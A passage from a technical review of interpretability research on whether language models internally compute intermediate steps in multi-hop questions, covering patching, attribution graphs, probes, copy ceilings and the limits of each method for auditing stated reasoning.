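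They then repeated the swap on 90 two-hop prompts. Exchanging only the J-space parts changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for ordinary lens vectors. Exchanging the much larger remainders did so in 28%.

The remainder might work by causing later layers to rebuild the concept in J-space. To prevent this, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space values at their original levels while they swapped the remainders, and the success rate fell to 6%. So on these prompts, the model seems to rely mainly on the small part of the representation that it could put into words.

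*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for a different task, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether to accept something. Exchanging the full hidden states over layers 19 to 30 lowered its acceptance rate from 46.7% to zero. Exchanging only the J-space parts left the rate between 45% and 46.7%, even with up to 200 lens vectors. Exchanging only the remainders had the full effect, and exchanging random subspaces had no effect.

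The same study also described the hidden states with another set of directions, the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a hidden state into a few active components). Exchanging the 25 most active features in each layer produced 75% of the full effect. A few directions could therefore carry most of the relevant information, but they were not the lens directions. An auditor who tested only the lens directions would have wrongly concluded that the information at those layers did not affect the decision.

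The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks. A decision about whether to accept something may not depend on a single nameable value such as "spider". But the second study shows that researchers should check, for each new model and task, whether the J-space part is the one that affects the output.

### What failed swaps may mean

If a model has a general representation of France, different parts of the model should be able to use it for different purposes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked for facts such as a country's capital, language or continent. They made the same swap from France to China each time, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent.

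The full test had 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. With 12 pairs of values for each kind, there were 192 trials. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of them, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, success varied widely by category, from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none of 48 for number words.

Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction, as number words were. The model may calculate with small numbers outside J-space, or its working representation of a number may not match the direction for the number's name. In many failed trials, the model still gave the original answer and ranked the intended one lower. More swaps succeeded at double strength, which suggests that some had been too weak.

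A failed swap therefore does not show that the model took a shortcut, and the failures on the 50 two-hop prompts do not show that it used one in 30% or 46% of cases. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a patch may also fail because the inserted value is incompatible with the rest of the prompt, several circuits do the same job, or the behaviour depends on many directions at once.

A swap that fails to change the output is more informative when the same swap works on another task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The model said "French" when asked to name the language, and its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.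 The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in both kinds of task. The model evidently wrote Spanish without relying on the representation it used to name the language.

The same split appeared in the task with lines of a fixed width. Swapping line lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties changed the reported length from 46 to 65, but the model still broke its lines at the same point. A model's report of a value and its use of that value can therefore depend on different representations. When a model explains its answer afterwards, it may correctly report one representation while another guides its behaviour.

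In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, the model that succeeded on only 6% of two-hop swaps had the highest success rate, 98%, on swaps meant to change which item the model reported thinking of. The lens directions could clearly influence its output, so the two-hop failures need another explanation. In the study, a concept can persist as the hidden state passes through the layers again, but a swap made with the lens from one pass does not, so a direction that works on one pass may not be the right one for the next.

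### Attribution graphs and the capital of Texas

Patching tests a place or a concept that researchers have already chosen. An attribution graph helps them find candidates, because it maps the influences between internal features on one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built each graph in several steps:

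1. They trained a replacement for the model's perceptrons. It has 30 million features, which are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They ran this replacement on a prompt, using the attention patterns from the original model. "Error nodes" made up for the remaining differences between the two.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and removed the features and links that contributed little.
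4. They grouped related features by hand into "supernodes" and labelled them.

Lindsey and colleagues graphed how a model's internal features interacted as it completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the correct answer, "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, and the model appears to have used both routes at the same time.

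A graph describes the replacement model rather than the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its main links in Claude. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for naming a capital, and Claude gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

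To change the intermediate value, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Substituting a place that is not a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into a process meant for states.

This shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much it normally contributes compared with the direct route. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is more drastic than switching them off. If the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, it would describe one route correctly and leave out the other. Whether that counts as faithful depends on how complete an explanation has to be.

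The method has serious gaps. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are selected successes. Their graphs also take attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for studying model internals, the OpenMOSS group has since added interpretable attention to such graphs. Neuronpedia now offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

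Gurnee and colleagues built a simpler kind of graph from lens vectors, which are already labeled with words. They used it to choose the arithmetic swaps that turned 49 into 70 or 133. But most of the influence on the output passed through unlabeled remainders, so these graphs are much less complete than graphs based on trained features.

### When the intermediate result arrives too late

Before these experiments on Claude, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used patching to investigate why open models failed two-hop questions even when they could state both facts. It studied six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families and excluded questions that a model could answer with part of the wording missing.

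Using Patchscopes, they usually found the bridge entity in early layers, at the last token of the first hop. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", that means finding John Lennon at "Imagine". In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token of the prompt at layer 13.5. When the model failed, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 11.9. The bridge entity also became readable later in failed cases in three of the other five models.

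Biran and colleagues proposed that the model sometimes identifies John Lennon too late, when the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed to find his spouse. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer and inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer of a new run on the same prompt. This back-patching lets the model process the state through its earlier layers again, without adding anything from another prompt.

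Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the token. The criterion was generous, because a case counted as repaired if any pair of layers led to the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and with that many attempts even an arbitrary edit might occasionally succeed. Biran and colleagues accept that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work. The results still show that some failed runs contained information from which the model could reach the answer.

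Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, used the same collection of questions to test whether models rely on the bridge entity at the last token. For the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located ...", replacing the representation of France with that of China should change the answer to "Renminbi". Such replacements worked in 85% of cases on Llama 3 8B Instruct and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. Replacing the second relation (for example, "official currency" with "capital", which should give "Paris") worked in only 55 to 56% of cases.

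The result for Qwen is hard to reconcile with Merin's finding that exchanging the country at the last token had no effect in Qwen2.5-7B in the layers he tested. Yao and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, other questions and a different patching procedure. Any of these, or a difference in the layers, could explain the disagreement. Neither experiment alone is therefore enough to support the broad claim that the model uses the country at the last token.

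Yao and colleagues also divided the failures into two groups. In the first, the model could answer some other two-hop question with the same bridge entity and second relation, such as another question about the capital of Russia. The bridge entity was readable at the last token in 60% of these cases for Llama and 64% for Qwen. In the second group, the model failed every such question, and the bridge entity was readable at the last token in fewer than 20% of cases.

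Back-patching usually worked better in the group where the bridge entity had reached the last token, which suggests that its signal had been too weak. In the group where it rarely had, copying the hidden state from the end of the first hop to the last token usually worked better. Resolving the bridge entity too late is therefore only one of several reasons why a model may fail to combine two facts it knows.

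Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found another reason when they changed the order of the words. Llama 2 7B completed 568 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", in which all three entities were people. It gave the right answer in 52.3% of cases, but in 42.4% it gave the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother, as the answer instead of using it for the next step. In those failures, late layers drew heavily on information at the word "mother's", which promoted the mother more than her husband.

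## Whether the model takes the intermediate step at all

If a model gets from Lyon to Paris without using France, an explanation that includes France as a step is unfaithful. Researchers can test for such shortcuts without looking at hidden states, either by asking questions whose answers the model is unlikely to have memorised or by controlling which facts it learns.

### Questions that leave little room for shortcuts

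Experiments in early 2024 tested whether open models perform both hops when completing two-hop prompts. The evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* then tried to exclude memorised answers. It measures latent composability, which is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without writing out the middle step, counting only questions for which it knows both single facts. One example is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often seen Johansson and the United States in the same text could answer this without knowing the year. The paper's dataset, SOCRATES, therefore leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might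 have appeared together in training text. It also leaves out questions a model could answer by guessing.

The best models reached a latent composability of about 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. With a chain of thought, models did much better. If a model can answer a question only after writing down the year, the written year is probably part of the computation. This is less clear for countries, because the model can often answer without a chain of thought.

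Nobody can be sure that such a dataset is free of shortcuts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that it is hard to search a whole training corpus for texts that reveal an answer.

### Longer chains and newer models

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) links unrelated facts through numbers, which makes memorisation unlikely. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the model has to name the 1937 winner. It had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and always guessing the most common answer would have given less than 5% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5, at least, got 99.7% of the single facts right, so recalling them was not the obstacle.

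In some runs, Greenblatt added filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four hops. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so progress has not been steady. Models released since then may do better.

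The filler tokens gave the models more room to compute, although the numbers in them had nothing to do with the question. So if a chain of thought improves a model's accuracy, that alone doesn't show that the model used what the chain says.

The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results. The model's poor results on four hops make hidden reasoning less likely.

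Smaller models do poorly even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, followed by three sentences that each said one person was born in the same year as another, and asked for a birth year that required combining two of these statements. Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

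### Facts that a model learns separately

Researchers have more control if they invent the facts and teach them to a model by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They taught these to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, with the two facts of each pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included two-hop questions and answers, so the models could learn to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs, with questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

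The models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the right city about as low a probability as a city taken from another question.

Other ways of supplying the facts worked better:

| Where the two facts came from | Result without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
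| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from original training | About 20% correct |

If a model answers correctly after seeing both facts in the same document, that is only weak evidence that it took two steps. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model that sees Russ and Showing in the same document can learn to go directly from one to the other.

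The last row is stronger evidence. In one case, Llama 3 8B learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and it could already name Scala's creator. No text had linked Hassan-Virtanen to that creator, so a model that reliably answers such questions has to identify the language first. The 20% understates this ability because the model could recall only about 65% of the second facts, so it answered roughly a third of the questions for which it had both facts.

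For the pairs that failed, Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B. The first was to control which layers stored each fact, because a model that stores "Hay was born in Showing" in an earlier layer than "Russ is married to Hay" retrieves Hay too late to look up the city. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so this problem alone could not explain accuracy at chance level. Training the first fact of each pair into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24 did not help.

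The second remedy was to train the bridge entity into the hidden states. At layer 10, at the last token of the words describing the bridge entity, they added a penalty to the normal training loss:

total loss = language loss + c × bridge loss

One version of the bridge loss was high unless the logit lens gave the bridge entity, here "Hay". Another was high unless the hidden state resembled the model's input embedding for "Hay". The bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on new ones, where the two-hop answers also remained poor. The model had learned to represent the right name for the training questions but had not learned how to find it for new ones.

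Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity has to play two roles that training never connects. "Hay" is an output when the model learns about Russ's marriage, but an input when it learns where Hay was born. The hidden state that makes a model say "Hay" may not help it look up facts about Hay. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and reads it back in.

### Models trained from scratch

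Small models that learn only invented facts can fully master multi-hop questions. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on facts about 500 people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They then asked the models questions with two, three or four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?"

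The models reached 100% accuracy on new questions of all three lengths. Two hops took about 20,000 training questions, three hops took ten times as many, and four hops took a hundred times as many. The increase seems to come from the number of possible combinations, since 20 relations give 400 sequences of two but 160,000 sequences of four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the original amount of data was enough for four hops.

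Introducing easier questions first cut the requirement for four hops from a hundred times the original amount to five times. Mixing questions of all lengths from the start helped much less.

In the four-hop model, probes found all the bridge entities at the last token of the prompt. To see whether the model used them, Yao, Du and colleagues replaced the hidden state at that token with one from a question that differed in a single entity of the chain. Changing the first entity had its main effect in the first layer, changing the second in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones in deeper layers. The model looked up the entities one after another, so a chain of thought that listed them in order would describe its method correctly.

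The paper also proves that the number of layers must eventually grow with the number of hops. In its questions, the relations come before the person's name. The model can prepare a summary of the relations, but it has to carry this summary through its attention heads to the tokens at the end. These can carry only a limited amount of information, which leads to the bound:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits per value, d the length of a hidden state, and H the number of attention heads per layer. The bound holds for the worst possible set of relations and assumes that the person's name does not affect where the model attends.

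The bound is also very loose. With 16-bit values, a hidden state of 768 numbers and 12 heads, as in the smallest GPT-2, it would not require a second layer until k exceeded a million. The observed layer-by-layer lookup is therefore better evidence about how these models work than the theorem is.

A model may also find the bridge entity and fail to use it. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on a large set of single facts, but built its two-hop training questions from only some of them. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been used in those training questions, but it always failed if that fact had appeared only on its own.

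The logit lens showed the bridge entity by layer 5, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers formed it correctly even in the failed cases, while the upper layers failed to use it. When the model answers a question about a single fact, it already has the answer by layer 5 and the upper layers only turn it into output, so they never learn to look up that fact from a bridge entity. Training the upper layers further on single facts, supplied as hidden states, substantially improved results on the failed cases. A probe alone would have suggested that nothing was wrong, because the bridge entity was present even when the model failed.

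Liu and colleagues doubt that the orderly lookup in such models carries over to models trained on ordinary text. In those models, they sometimes found the answer readable before the bridge entity. They also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the first fact.

### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a simple way to make small models answer two-hop questions that were absent from their training data. A model that learns that a leads to b and that b leads to c normally can't get from a to c. It often can if the training data also contains the trivial example "b leads to b", which they call an identity bridge.

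At first sight, this repairs the mismatch between b as an output and b as an input. But Lin and colleagues show that even a one-layer model with no selective attention benefits. Such a model only adds up scores from the tokens in the question:

score(c) = W(a, c) + W(r₁, c) + W(r₂, c)

r₁ and r₂ are the two relations, and W is a table of how much each token raises the score of each answer. The relations mainly determine whether the answer should be a bridge entity or a final answer, and token a determines which one. No step computes b. Training with the identity bridge makes token b raise the scores of both b and c. Because gradient descent tends towards solutions in which different tasks share structure, token a comes to raise the score of c as well. The model therefore learns a shortcut from a to c from single facts, although a and c never appear together in training.

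This is a problem for tests that try to rule out shortcuts by excluding texts in which the subject and the answer appear together. The shortcut gave almost perfect accuracy when each subject had only one possible two-hop answer, but accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues raised the number to nine. The accuracy of standard GPT-2 models fell in much the same way as the one-layer model's, which suggests that they rely on a similar association. With smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), GPT-2 did better, and its hidden state after the first hop moved closer to that of the bridge entity.

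To look for the same shortcut in large pretrained models, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned them on single facts and then left the first relation out of the question. For example, they might prompt a model for the city in which a novel "was born", without mentioning its author. When fine-tuning had enabled the model to answer the full two-hop question, it had also made the right city much more probable on the shortened prompt. They interpret this as evidence of a direct link from novel to city. However, a novel can't be born in a city, so the model may have treated the prompt as being about the author and still taken both steps.

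### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models do their intermediate reasoning in extra hidden vectors instead of text. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI, a method for training such models. CODI trains the same model both as a teacher that writes out every step and as a student that produces six vectors and then the answer. Training pushes the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

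The task was to update a number repeatedly:

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5 after subtracting 50. The second step gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. This is a two-hop problem with 5 as its intermediate variable.

On two-hop problems, a small three-layer model computed the intermediate value. The value was readable with the logit lens at all six vectors, and patching near the start of the sequence restored the right answer after the researchers corrupted the second input. Patching the later vectors had no effect, although the value was still readable there. The model passed the last input almost directly to the position where it gave the answer and combined it there with the intermediate value.

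Liang and Pan could read both intermediate values in three-hop problems. From four hops on, they could reliably read only the last one or two, including in a problem with 31 hops. They found no trace of the earlier values at the input tokens either. Using more vectors or a larger model did not change this. The teacher's text listed every step, so it would have been a poor description of what could be read from the student's hidden states.

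The proposed explanation is that the task doesn't require the model to keep all the information from earlier steps. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives the same result for 3, 8, 13 and every other number that differs from them by a multiple of 5, so ten possible earlier values become indistinguishable. When inputs are drawn uniformly from 1 to 49, about 59% of steps lose information this way. The answer then depends mostly on the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest.

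With a prime modulus such as 41, where no step loses information, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. A second task, in which Liang and Pan directly controlled how much information each step lost, showed the same pattern. The models were small and the problems artificial, but the results show that a model can get the right answer without representing every step a person would write down.

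### Detecting shortcuts from internal signals

For an auditor, it would be useful to know whether a particular answer came from a shortcut. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, propose a measure that compares traces of the bridge entity with traces of the answer. They apply the logit lens at the last token of the question's subject, such as "Machu Picchu", and take the 1,000 most probable tokens. The attribute rate, AR, of an entity is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia passages about it. The measure is then:

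ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer))

A positive value indicates that the model went through the bridge entity, and a value of zero or below indicates a shortcut. In Llama 2 7B, the attribute rate of the bridge entity was 58% in cases labelled as two-step reasoning but only 5% in cases labelled as shortcuts. The rate for the answer was similar in both, at 38% and 35%. Across eight models, the measure agreed with the labels in about 86 to 92% of cases.

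Two interventions support it. Weakening the tokens related to the bridge entity in the hidden state lowered the probability of the right answer. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to associate subjects directly with answers, the bridge entity's rate in the two-step cases fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's rate hardly changed.

The accuracy figures cover only clear cases. Of 4,728 two-hop questions for Llama 2 7B, 1,878 counted as shortcuts, 328 counted as two-step reasoning, and the rest fit neither group. Shortcuts were so much more common that even a 10% error rate matters. At the reported accuracy, the measure would label about 470 of the clear cases as two-step reasoning, but nearly 40% of those would actually be shortcuts.

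The labels are also a problem for checking stated reasoning. A question counted as two-step reasoning only if the expected bridge entity appeared in the model's chain of thought, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may not match the internal process. An auditor who used their measure to test whether a chain was faithful would be relying on a detector whose accuracy was judged partly against such chains.

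## How reliable the measurements are where the truth is known

Researchers can test a probe or a patch on cases they built themselves, so that they don't have to judge it against a model's own chain of thought. For example, they can change one digit in a question and know that any later difference came from that change. They can also train a small model on a task that never requires a certain value, in which case any method that shows the model using that value is wrong. Merin ran many such tests and found that ordinary probes both detect values the model didn't use and miss values it did. His patches did better, but older work and a recent study from Brown University describe ways patches can also mislead.

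### Minimal pairs and the digit that probes miss

Merin used minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token, to show that standard probes can miss a copied digit. He made 137 families of ten such prompts from 77 word problems.

Almost any change to a prompt changes later hidden states, so he tested whether the digit leaves the same trace in different questions. He subtracted the family's average state from each prompt's state, which removes everything the ten prompts share. He then trained a linear probe on some questions and tested it on others. At the last token of the prompt, the probe's average accuracy was at least 79% in every model, and 92 to 97% in Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers up to four times.

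Standard probes, given one word problem at a time, never exceeded 52% there. The last doubling of their training data, to about 45,000 questions, added less than one percentage point on the original type of test question.

The digit is hard to find because it leaves a much smaller trace than the differences between questions do. In Ouro-1.4B, the ten versions of a question differed from each other only 5 to 7% as much as different questions did. When prompts differed only in their numbers, as in "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe identified both numbers almost perfectly.

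Minimal pairs can't replace ordinary probes, because the method needs other versions of the question being tested. It can show that a digit is present, but not which digit a new prompt contains. The large gap between the two methods has been shown only for copied digits. In small models given prompts with fixed wording, an ordinary probe found a computed value about as well as minimal pairs did.

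The same experiments show how a probe can predict a value that the model has not computed. When Merin added an irrelevant sentence about park benches, the minimal-pair probe identified the benches' colour at the end of the prompt in 99 to 100% of cases. Every token he varied had a detectable effect there. If a probe at that token predicts the sum of two numbers, the model may have added them, or it may only have copied both numbers there and the probe computed the sum.

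### How much copies can explain

Suppose a hidden state contains only separate copies of two inputs, a and b:

h = f(a) + g(b)

Here f and g can be any functions that turn a digit into a vector. A linear probe then gives each possible result k a score of

scoreₖ = wₖ · f(a) + wₖ · g(b)

Each score is the sum of one number that depends on a and another that depends on b. A probe given only labels for the two digits can produce any scores of this form, so its accuracy is the most that copies of the digits alone can explain. Merin calls this accuracy the copy ceiling.

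A small example shows why the ceiling is below 100%. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the probe decide whether their sum is odd. If s(a, b) is the score for "odd" minus the score for "even", then s(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) for some u and v. To be right every time, the probe needs s(0,1) and s(1,0) to be positive and s(0,0) and s(1,1) to be negative. But

s(0,1) + s(1,0) = u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)

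The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right from copies of a and b. If it gets all four right, the model must have combined them.

In word problems with the answer a + b − c, Merin probed Ouro-1.4B for a + b just before the model wrote the answer's last digit. The probe's accuracy was about 21 percentage points above the copy ceiling. This shows that the model had combined the numbers, but not that it had added them.

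### Changing the operation

A network can mix two inputs without calculating anything useful from them, and such a mixture may make a + b and a − b equally easy for a probe to find. Merin therefore wrote each problem in two versions that differ only in the operation. In one, a friend gives a girl some stickers, and in the other the friend takes some from her. If the model calculates the intermediate result, its state should represent the sum in the first version and the difference in the second.

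He measured this by comparing the evidence for the two results:

D₊ = evidence for a + b minus evidence for a − b, when the problem requires addition

D₋ = evidence for a − b minus evidence for a + b, when the problem requires subtraction

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the state always favours sums, this raises D₊ and lowers D₋ by the same amount, so it cancels out in I.

The first version of this operation swap used probe accuracy as evidence. Merin tested it on arithmetic problems at the token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the intermediate result, when the model must already have computed that result. The test missed the computation, because I was only 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05. Probes at that token could read even random functions of the two inputs with 99 to 100% accuracy. They read the sum and the difference just as well, so neither could score much higher than the other.

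He replaced accuracy with the share of variation in the hidden states that each result explains, after removing the variation that copies explain. To set a threshold, he built 420 sets of artificial states that contained copies and generic mixtures but no intermediate result. For each set, he divided I by the share that the required result explained. The largest ratio was 0.19, and he set the threshold at 0.30.

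The new version then passed two tests on material not used to design it, with ratios of 0.65 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 in Mistral-7B. It gave no false positives in 420 new artificial sets and one false positive in another 270 built for a different task. But it was inconclusive three tokens before the model wrote the result, so failing to detect a value that early is weak evidence that the value is absent.

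### The copy-controlled clamp

The operation swap tests whether a value is present. To test whether the model uses it, Merin used what he calls a clamp:

1. He averages the hidden states for each possible value of the intermediate result. The differences between these averages give a set of directions that represent the result.
2. He finds the directions for the copied input in the same way and removes them from the first set.
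3. In a new run, he replaces the part of the hidden state along the remaining directions with the same part from a partner problem.
4. He checks whether the output changes to the one that the partner's value implies, and compares this with the effect of replacing a random set of directions.

The edit is h′ = h + P(h_partner − h), where P projects a vector onto the remaining directions. The verdict is "used" if the predicted change occurs at least 10 percentage points more often than with random directions and the uncertainty interval lies above zero. It is "not used" if the upper end of that interval is below 2 points, and "unclear" otherwise.

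Removing the copied digit from the clamp can change the conclusion. In one arithmetic task, the clamp changed the model's written intermediate result in 30% of pairs when the copied digit was included, but in only 2% when it was removed.

The clamp gave the right verdict in the main tests where the answer was known:

| Known case | Right verdict | Effect beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B is about to write the value | Used | 61 points |
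| Qwen2.5-7B has written the value and needs it four tokens later | Used | 81 points |
| The unwritten country in a two-hop question, at the city's token | Used | 79 points |
| The same country at the last token of the prompt | Not used | 0 points |
| Small models that need an unwritten value | Used | 60 to 98 points in all five models |
| Small models that never need that value | Not used | No "used" verdict in any of five models |

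The first two tests were easy, because the value was the next token or the token being edited. The two-hop test, which covered 1,038 cities, is more relevant to stated reasoning.

The choice of layer also matters. At the last token, where the country was readable but unused, replacing the entire state had no effect through layer 20. At layer 24 it changed the answer every time, because the model had worked out the capital by then. A researcher who patched only layer 24 might wrongly conclude that the model was using the country there, when the patch had transferred the finished answer.

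Merin trained the small models, which were six-layer transformers, from scratch. Each prompt contained two numbers to add or subtract, then six filler tokens, then a third number. To answer, the model had to compute the first result, look it up in a fixed scrambled table and add the third number, all modulo 23. The clamp detected the unwritten result at the semicolon after the first two numbers, eight tokens before the answer.

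The operation swap gave a positive result at every scored position in these models, including the filler tokens. The value could be read at the fillers, with 90 to 100% accuracy in four of the five models, but the clamp had no effect there. A positive operation swap is therefore evidence that the value is present at a position, but not that the model uses it there.

Merin used another kind of patch to establish where the small models held the value, so this part of the truth was not known purely by construction. The models that never needed the value provide a more independent check.

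The clamp can also miss a value that the model uses. In one test on the same small models, removing the directions for both inputs left only 26 to 44% of the value's directions, and the clamp then detected the value in three of five models. In one of the other two, the verdict was "not used", even though clamping without this removal changed the answer in 97% of pairs. Removing the input directions prevents some false positives, but it may cause false negatives if the model represents the value and its inputs in overlapping directions.

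Results were less clear for Ouro-1.4B. The representation of a + b followed the operation, but the clamp changed the answer in only about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. Since a + b equals the answer plus c, the model might instead have worked out the answer first and mixed it with a copy of c. No probe can use the last digits alone to tell whether the model did this or computed a + b directly, because both give the same number.

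### Earlier warnings about probes

Researchers worried about false positives from probes long before they applied probes to chains of thought. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech finds grammar in a model or learns the task itself. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

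On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, the two kinds of probe were equally accurate but differed greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| The same network with its hidden layer cut from 1,000 units to 10 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

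Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words were easier to recognise there.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that a hidden state cannot contain information about random labels, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. The copy ceiling avoids part of this problem because it is based on the premise that hidden states contain the inputs, and it estimates how much a probe could achieve from them.

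*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from earlier positions in the chain, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. As a control task, the study shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes in its main analysis beat these controls, which shows that they detected more than position.

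Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the property the probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by removing a property, such as part of speech, from a model's hidden states and measuring how its word predictions changed. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property to predict words.

### The dispute over patching along one direction

A patch can produce exactly the predicted answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

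h = (x, 0, x), and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output does not depend on h₁. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so only h₃ normally carries the number.

Now suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in part of the hidden state for the input 5. The patch covers only the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch spreads this difference equally over h₁ and h₂:

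(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5

The output is what a successful patch would produce, even though this patch left h₃ unchanged. The patch activated h₂, which is normally inactive, by using a difference in h₁ that normally has no effect.

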